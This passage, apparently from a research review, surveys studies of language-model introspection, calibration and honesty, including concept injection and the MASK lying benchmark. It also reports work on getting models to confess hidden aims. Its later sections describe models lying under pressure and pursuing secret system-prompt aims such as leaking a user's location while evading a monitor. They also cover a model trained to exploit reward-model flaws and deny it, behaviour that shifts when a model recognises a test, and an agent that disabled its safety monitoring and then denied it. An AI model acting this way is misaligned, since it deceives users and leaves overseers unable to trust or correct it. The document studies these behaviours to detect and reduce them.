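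Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. To measure this, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt said that the earlier response had been lost. If $c$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_0$ the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

$$\text{Lift} = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.375. A model that changes every answer in the game scores 1.

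Most models scored above zero, but they could have done so without predicting their answers. A model could pick an option at random, pick one it considered implausible, or make its choices more erratic. Ackerman checked for these strategies in 12 models, counting reasoning settings separately. On the multiple-choice facts, ten changed their answers more often in the game than in the neutral version. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies could explain. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had ranked second at baseline.

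Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They were also more likely to repeat answers they had been sure of, although those should be the easiest to predict. They may have known what they had said but not believed it was wrong, which would look the same in the game as failing to predict the answer.

Different models succeeded at the two games, even though both used the same questions, so Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer is a separate and rarer skill than judging confidence. If judging confidence in an answer doesn't guarantee that a model can predict that answer, there is little reason to expect it to guarantee that the model can predict its own behavior in an unfamiliar situation.

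### Models predicting themselves and each other

A model may still be able to learn to predict its own answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 examples of questions about the models' own hypothetical responses. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. Others asked whether the model would produce an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

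Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed their most common response. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of prompts. To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues also trained each model on the same kind of examples of another model's behaviour:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when another model predicts it |
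|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples.

The trained models' predictions also matched how often their less likely responses occurred, even though the training examples included only the most likely response. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On one task, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7. Training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

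In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model therefore wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can't simulate a whole story before producing its first word.

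Llama's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared for a behaviour that matters more to users, which is whether it would abandon an answer after being asked "Are you sure?" When Binder and colleagues trained both models to predict this, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Self-prediction training also did not consistently help with other kinds of self-knowledge, except for one task that closely resembled the training.

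### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no privileged access in 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. They measured each model's preference both by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences and by asking it which was better English.

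If a model has access to its own probabilities, its stated judgements should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But two models that learned from similar text will have similar probabilities anyway, so Song and colleagues included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a model that differed only in this way. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also showed no sign of introspection.

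Both results could be correct, partly because Binder's models were trained to predict their own behavior and Song's were not. In both studies, models without this training did poorly.

The studies also differ in the kinds of outside model they used for comparison. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model nearly identical to Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour almost as well as Llama did, but Binder and colleagues did not test this. The studies differ in subject matter too. Most capable models agree about English grammar, so there is less for a model to know about itself in that area than there is when it predicts the second character of an arbitrary response.

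However, comparing a model with a near-twin can hide real introspection. Suppose a model's judgements correlate 0.50 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate 0.95 with its twin's. If the judgements draw only on the model's own probabilities, they will correlate 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 with the twin's, only 0.025 less than with its own. Under this assumption, agreement rises linearly with similarity, with no extra jump when a model is compared with itself. Song and colleagues looked for such a jump as evidence of introspection.

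Both ways of measuring preference gave mostly correct answers, but they often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. So the models' statements about grammar did not closely reflect the probabilities they use to generate text.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) did find that models without special training, including several from leading developers, did better on average at tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The models predicted a particular word of their own response and the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. They also identified which of several similar questions had led to a response, and guessed secret words from their own clues. But the other models were not nearly identical to the ones they were compared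 with, so a similar style of writing might account for some of the advantage.

The results also suggest that self-prediction involves more than one ability. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest at predicting words and choices, but got only 42% on matching responses to questions, compared with 61% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Detecting an injected concept

These experiments test predictions of behaviour. To check reports about internal states, Lindsey created the states himself, with a method called concept injection.

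Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on text related to a concept, such as words in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on ordinary text to get a pattern that represents the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity on some trials and asked whether it noticed anything. When he added the pattern for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

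Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best point in the network and the best strength. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. They also reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own words. Only the detection and the name can be checked. Any added description of the thought as intense or unnatural may be made up.

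Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state internally before describing it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition. If an injected pattern for love makes a model say it is thinking about love, the pattern may simply have made the word more likely. He therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, which requires a step beyond producing the word.

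In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models tended to call the word an accident, but often accepted it as intentional if he had also injected the concept of bread into their earlier activity. The part of the network where changes most affected this ability to judge intent was different from the part that mattered most for detecting injected thoughts, so these two closely related kinds of introspective report may rely on different mechanisms.

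### Simpler explanations

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) looks for simpler explanations of the results of two kinds of experiment. In the first kind, researchers group sentences by the activity they cause inside a model. They then show the model some labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones. The model might succeed by sensing its own activity, but it could also infer the labels from what the sentences mean.

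To test this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only basic representations of the input words, not the model's later processing. These classifiers did as well as the models or better. In one task, where models had to report how strongly they held conflicting beliefs, Gemma 3 27B scored 48% on one set of labels and a classifier scored 57%. In another task, when the researchers used labels that still reflected the model's activity but had no connection to meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

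This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the prompt is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues were concerned instead that the models might detect only that something was unusual, so they added trials with no injection in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to keep bringing it up.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, much as Claude could, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues offered prompt manipulation as a third option, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, so it is unclear whether they would have made the same mistake.

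Whether this counts against introspection depends on whether a model has to report the cause of its state or only the state itself. A prompt about an obsession presumably puts the model in an unusual state. A model that detects this state but gives the wrong cause has still detected something about itself.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight smaller open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and found no ability to report internal changes. He altered one part of a model's activity, or only pretended to, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Across the main set of trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

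The models' activity contained the information: a probe detected the change in two of the models, with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. Ferrara also tested a model trained to report such changes. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the changes were new to it. So the test could detect an accurate report, and the ordinary models failed because they did not report the information in their activity.

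One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, was less confident in its yes-or-no answer when Ferrara had altered its activity, although the answer itself never changed. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

This is weak evidence that confidence and introspection share a signal, because disrupting a model's activity in any way might make it less confident. Ferrara planned to rule this out with random changes that were equally disruptive, but matched the disruption closely in only one of the eight models.

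### The circuits behind the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injected concept to a report and found a two-stage circuit. By default, one group of features pushes the model to answer "No" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. An injection activates many other features, which weaken the first group and allow the model to say "Yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection and still name the wrong concept.

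The ability to detect injections depends heavily on training. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. OLMo 3.1 32B first detected injections accurately after training that compared better and worse responses. Training it only to imitate good responses did not produce this ability.

Training also appears to suppress these reports. The researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, because they suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a small fixed addition to the network's activity, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. A low score on an introspection test may therefore reflect suppressed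 reporting rather than an inability to detect changes.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the affected word or answer "none". A model that had only become more inclined to report an injection would name the right word just 10% of the time.

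| Model | Correct word after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These models are about as small as Ferrara's but did far better. The question was different. Zou and colleagues also tested only concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials, so the scores are higher than they would be for typical concepts. Random changes of the same size did not produce correct answers, so the models were responding to more than the strength of the disturbance.

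Zou and colleagues identified two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select its location. When they reset the first group to its normal activity, the model mostly stopped reporting a location, even though the second group still carried that information. A model can therefore hold accurate information about itself and fail to report it.

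### Whether calibration counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is the same kind of ability as calibration. For Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, calibration is itself a form of introspection, because the model describes how it expects to perform. They compare the chance of success $q$ that a model states before answering with its results over $N$ attempts at the same question:

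$$\text{score}\left(q,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is highest on average when $q$ equals the true chance of success. Pres and colleagues say models trained to raise this score give "faithful summaries of future behavior".

Binder and colleagues also treat knowing what one knows as a kind of self-prediction. They point out that a model can work out the second character of its response from the response alone, but whether the response is correct also depends on the world, which the model can't inspect. A model could therefore predict its answer perfectly and still be badly calibrated because it believes something false.

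Sceptics reply that a model can be calibrated by judging how hard a question is instead of judging its own knowledge. Suppose Model A gets a question about a minor composer right in nine of ten attempts, and Model B gets it right in one of ten. On a second question, their success rates are reversed. If both models say 50% each time, both are perfectly calibrated over the two questions, but neither has shown that it can tell which one it is more likely to get right. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that much of real models' confidence is based on the question in this way, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour are similarly generic.

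Singh and colleagues make the objection more general by noting that confidence can track accuracy even if a model has no representation of its own thinking. A strong memory of a fact could make both the right answer and high confidence more likely, even if nothing in the model represents the memory's strength. They require a report to depend on information that the input alone doesn't provide and to come from a representation of the model's own state.

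In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical standard, under which a model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested four models on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

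This standard makes part of the dispute testable. If a model's confidence is about itself, it should change when the model's knowledge changes and the question stays the same. Park and colleagues' invented events test this because a question's general difficulty doesn't indicate which invented facts a particular model has learned. Their trivia-trained model scored about the same as a model that answered "I know this" for 60% of the facts it knew and 35% of those it didn't. Ashuach and colleagues also used probes and found a small amount of private information about factual answers, but not about mathematics.

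Confidence about facts can therefore meet the requirement of privileged access, but only weakly in the models tested so far. Neither result meets Singh and colleagues' stricter requirement, because a simple familiarity signal could produce both. This doesn't affect a user who only wants to know which answers to trust, but it matters for predicting other self-reports. A familiarity signal, such as the one from circuits that recognise known names, would help little in reporting an injected concept or a hidden aim.

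Singh and colleagues suggest that better evidence would be a signal representing "my processing is abnormal" that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging or adjusting its confidence. The lower confidence of Ferrara's Qwen model may be an example of such use. To confirm this, a researcher could alter the circuits that detect injections and measure whether the model's calibration on facts changes.

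## From admitting factual errors to admitting hidden aims

Concept injection mostly tests whether a model has accurate information about itself. Honest disclosure matters more when the model has a reason to hide that information, such as a developer's instruction to pursue an aim its user wouldn't want. Some experiments suggest that training a model to admit factual errors also makes it more likely to admit such an aim.

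### Lying and being wrong

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, measures honesty separately from knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, each built on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each one, a person wrote a prompt that pressures the model to state something false. Ren and colleagues also ask the model the same question neutrally, three times directly and, if the answer is yes or no, twice more indirectly. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the reply given under pressure with the belief.

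If a model gives the true poverty rate, 11.4%, when asked neutrally but writes a press statement putting it below 5%, it has lied. If it believed the lower figure, the same statement would be honest but wrong. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do replies about things on which the model has no stable belief.

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

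The second correlation may exaggerate how much worse the larger models behaved. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model can't be counted as lying about a proposition if it has no stable belief about it. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so they had more chances to lie. Suppose two models each lie about half of the propositions on which they have stable beliefs. If one has stable beliefs on 60% of the propositions and the other on 90%, their lie rates will be 30% and 45%. Even allowing for this, the results give no sign that models become more honest as they learn more.

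Models' stated preferences predicted their honesty better. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes that included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. The models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes lied less often, with a correlation of about −0.52 over all the examples. An instruction to be honest also raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models, by 12.2% and 8.8%, even though it can't have added to their factual knowledge.

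MASK treats a belief as something a model either has or lacks, so it can't detect exaggerated confidence. A model that is 60% sure of the poverty rate and states it as a certainty would pass.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o would admit its lies. After each reply, they asked it to step out of its role and say whether it had been truthful. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This is partly a check on the benchmark, but it also suggests that GPT-4o could often recognise its own lies. However, the follow-up question was designed to remove the pressure to lie, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o would admit to lying while under that pressure.

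### Training a model to own up

The main evidence that candour about factual errors can extend to hidden aims comes from Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 770 short dialogues based on 385 school-level questions, using each question once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant truthfully says yes or no.

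Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on both parts of these dialogues, so it learned both to give false answers and to admit them. It gave false answers to 39% of new questions, and it was right 96% of the time about whether an answer was true.

They then gave the model much longer jobs. Its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) gave it a hidden aim and told it to keep that aim secret. While booking travel for a conference, it had to choose American Airlines even though other flights were far cheaper. While planning a day trip, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. As a tutor, it had to obtain the user's email address in one job and send the user a suspicious link in another. In control runs, the model had the same job but no hidden aim.

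After each run, Li and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about what it had been doing. They scored its answers with F1, which penalises both missed aims and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the times the model admitted a real hidden aim, $FN$ the times it denied one, and $FP$ the times it confessed to an aim it didn't have. Half of the runs had a hidden aim, so always denying would score 0 and always confessing would score 0.67.

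Li and colleagues used two questions on each topic. They also had the trained model answer questions about runs that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out:

| Topic of the two questions | GPT-4.1 before training | Trained model, own runs | Trained model, GPT-4.1's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.86 and 0.81 |
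| Compliance | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 | 0.87 and 0.70 |
| Harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 | 0.22 and 0.51 |

The score of 0.98 means the trained model admitted about 96% of the real aims, with false alarms in at most 1% of control interrogations. It did much worse when asked whether its conduct was harmful. Some of the aims, such as booking expensive flights, aren't obviously harmful, and Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to call itself "unsafe".

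Getting the model to describe its aim was harder. Li and colleagues split each aim into three details. For the flights, the details were that the model favoured one airline, that the airline was American Airlines, and that the airline's flights were a worse deal. A detail counted as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the job, while the original GPT-4.1 revealed none. Supplying an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four jobs.

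How much the trained model revealed depended on how the questions were asked. It revealed most when the first question was multiple choice and the later ones were more open. When Li and colleagues dropped the first question and made the second more open, the model denied or refused more often. In some interrogations, when asked whether there were other details, it replied "Yes, my last reply was accurate", a stock phrase from its training dialogues.

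Training changed what the model admitted, but the model still completed the hidden aims about as often as before and was just as good at evading a monitoring model.

### Why candour might have spread

The model doesn't seem to have simply picked up a habit of confessing. In the control runs, it almost never confessed to an aim it didn't have, and half of its training dialogues required it to stand by a correct answer.

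The model might instead have become less obedient. Its system prompt told it to keep its hidden aims secret, so a model that ignores its system prompt more often will also confess more often. Li and colleagues tested this with 247 unrelated conflicts between a system prompt and a user, and found that the model's rate of following the system prompt fell from 72% to 61%. They traced the drop to the part of the training that taught the model to give false answers. They think the drop in obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

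Another of their experiments supports that view. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so that its belief conflicted with the truth. The model learned to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true when the training data labelled answers by the truth, and learned the reverse when the data labelled them by its belief.

Training on the truth mostly eliminated the effect on hidden aims, while training on the model's beliefs restored much of it. The first answers in the dialogues were the same in both versions, so any disobedience learned from them should have been the same too. The model seems instead to have generalized the practice of saying what it believes.

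Better access to its own aims is a less likely explanation. The aim was written in the prompt in plain words, and the original GPT-4.1 could read it well enough to carry it out. The trained model could also detect hidden aims nearly as well in runs it hadn't carried out (last column of the table), where it didn't need privileged access because the aim was in the text it was given. It did reveal fewer details about these runs on one of the four jobs, and cover stories became more effective, for reasons that Li and colleagues couldn't explain.

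The effect depended on the model learning to give the false answers itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied in the dialogue, it revealed no details on any job. This may be because GPT-4.1 could already judge such answers with 99% accuracy and had little to learn. Training it only to give false answers cut that accuracy to 72%, so it had more to learn from the admissions when it was trained on both.

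The instructions used during training also mattered. When every dialogue began with an instruction to admit factual mistakes, the trained model revealed nothing about its aim on two of the four jobs. It may have learned to follow a narrow instruction rather than to be more candid in general. With a broader instruction to value honesty above all else, the model revealed more on two jobs.

### Error admission and graded confidence

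Admitting an error and being calibrated are different skills. GPT-4.1 could answer the school-level questions in Li's training but had learned to get some of them wrong, so most of its false answers were not honest mistakes. It then gave only a yes or no about each answer. No version of the training taught it to say, for example, that it was 60% sure, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether its confidence became better calibrated.

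The experiment with hard questions gives some reason to doubt that calibration training would have the same effect. Calibration training uses an answer key, so a model that is confidently wrong learns to doubt something it believes. In the experiment, the labels that hardly carried over to hidden aims were of this kind. The comparison is rough, because in calibration training the model gives a number and the results are averaged over many questions, including plenty that it gets right. A direct test would train one copy of a model to state calibrated confidence and another to admit false answers, then question both about the same hidden aims.

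The results also come from training a single model, and models differ in how much they disclose before such training. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details of its hidden aims, while GPT-4.1 revealed none. When Li and colleagues began Claude's reply with an admission that it had a secret objective, it revealed everything. But if it had a cover story, it mentioned the story almost every time, and on three of the four jobs it revealed 40% to 48% less about the real aim. The trained GPT-4.1 used its cover story in only 10% to 32% of interrogations.

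The most important limit is that the researchers wrote the hidden aims into the prompt, where a model could repeat them. A model that acquires an aim during training can't do this, and it may be unable to put the aim into words. Li and colleagues caution that their results might not extend to such aims.

### Aims learned in training

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested aims of this kind in a copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained the copy to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a model's responses during training, and to deny doing so. One invented flaw was that the reward model favoured responses that mention countries' populations in brackets, even when the populations are irrelevant.

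Dietz and colleagues gave the copy a second "honest persona" in a small set of extra weights that they could switch on and off. They left these weights off while the model wrote its response, so training the persona couldn't change how the model behaved. They then switched the weights on and had the persona review the response.

| Reviewer | Responses with an exploit: flagged | Clean responses: passed |
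|---|---|---|
| The copy, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Persona trained on all 11 topics | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Persona trained on 7 topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The training for the last version excluded every topic related to exploiting rewards. Its seven topics included made-up statistics and assessing confidence, but also jailbreaks, unethical instructions and influence seeking. Candour about some kinds of misconduct therefore generalized to another, but it's impossible to tell how much the factual topics contributed.

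These figures also don't prove that the persona could tell why the model had written a particular response. The persona shares the weights of a model that had learned about the invented flaws, which ordinary Llama had never encountered. It could therefore recognise a population figure in brackets as a sign of an exploit, no matter who wrote it. A researcher could test this by having the persona review responses by ordinary Llama that happen to contain the same features. If the persona flagged those just as often, it would be relying on what it knew about the flaws. Even then, it would have revealed knowledge that the copy had learned to hide, which is useful to an auditor.

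The figures are also somewhat favourable, because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four wordings of the review request for each version and reported the results for the best one. They trained each version only once.

Dietz and colleagues compare their method with work at two AI companies in 2025. At OpenAI, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and these confessions left out little of the models' misbehaviour. They rewarded the confession's honesty separately from task performance. Under a single combined score, a model that had cheated might lose points by admitting it, and training would then favour concealment. Because this method directly rewards honest reports about conduct, its success doesn't show that honesty about facts extends to conduct.

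At Anthropic, Wang and colleagues found that training models to be more honest in the ordinary chat format can also improve their reports about themselves. This is closer to Li's result, because the honesty carried over from more general training. Both companies' methods and Li's change the weights that the model uses for its normal work, so they could affect its performance. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks, although their model had to be prompted to reason step by step because it had learned to answer briefly.

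### Separate honesty scores for one model

Developers now measure several kinds of honesty in the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives results for factual questions, for pressure to lie and for reports about the model's own work:

| What Anthropic tested | How Mythos 5.1 compares with earlier Claude models |
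|---|---|
| Abstaining on factual questions | Abstains less often than Mythos 5, with more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Net score on factual questions | Slightly below Mythos 5, within the margin of error, and above all the others |
| Refusing to assert known falsehoods under pressure | Worse than recent models |
| Not claiming that unfinished work is complete | Better than previous models |
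| Final reports that match what the model did in training | Among the best since Claude Opus 4.6 |

Mythos 5.1 became more willing to guess at facts, in line with the higher hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis found for Fable 5.1, but less likely to falsely claim success in its own work. Its honesty under pressure also fell, mainly because it more often obeyed system prompts that asked for false claims it considered fairly harmless. Obeying such a prompt is a different failing from guessing at a date, so the two may have increased together by coincidence.

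The previous version, Fable 5, had a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about its release, reports that it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. Yet Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the model's system card, reports that in a test of how honestly models summarise their coding work, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

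The measures don't always diverge. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than every other Claude model on nearly all of Anthropic's honesty measures. Training for all of these measures at once could explain this. The comparisons cover too few models, all from one company, to establish how closely the rankings agree, but they show that a model can become less cautious about facts while its reports about its own work become more honest.

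The scores for false claims of success come from about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one Claude model probed Mythos 5.1 and another judged its behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's readings of the models' internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 35% of sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. False denials do happen outside such tests. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened safety monitoring and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).
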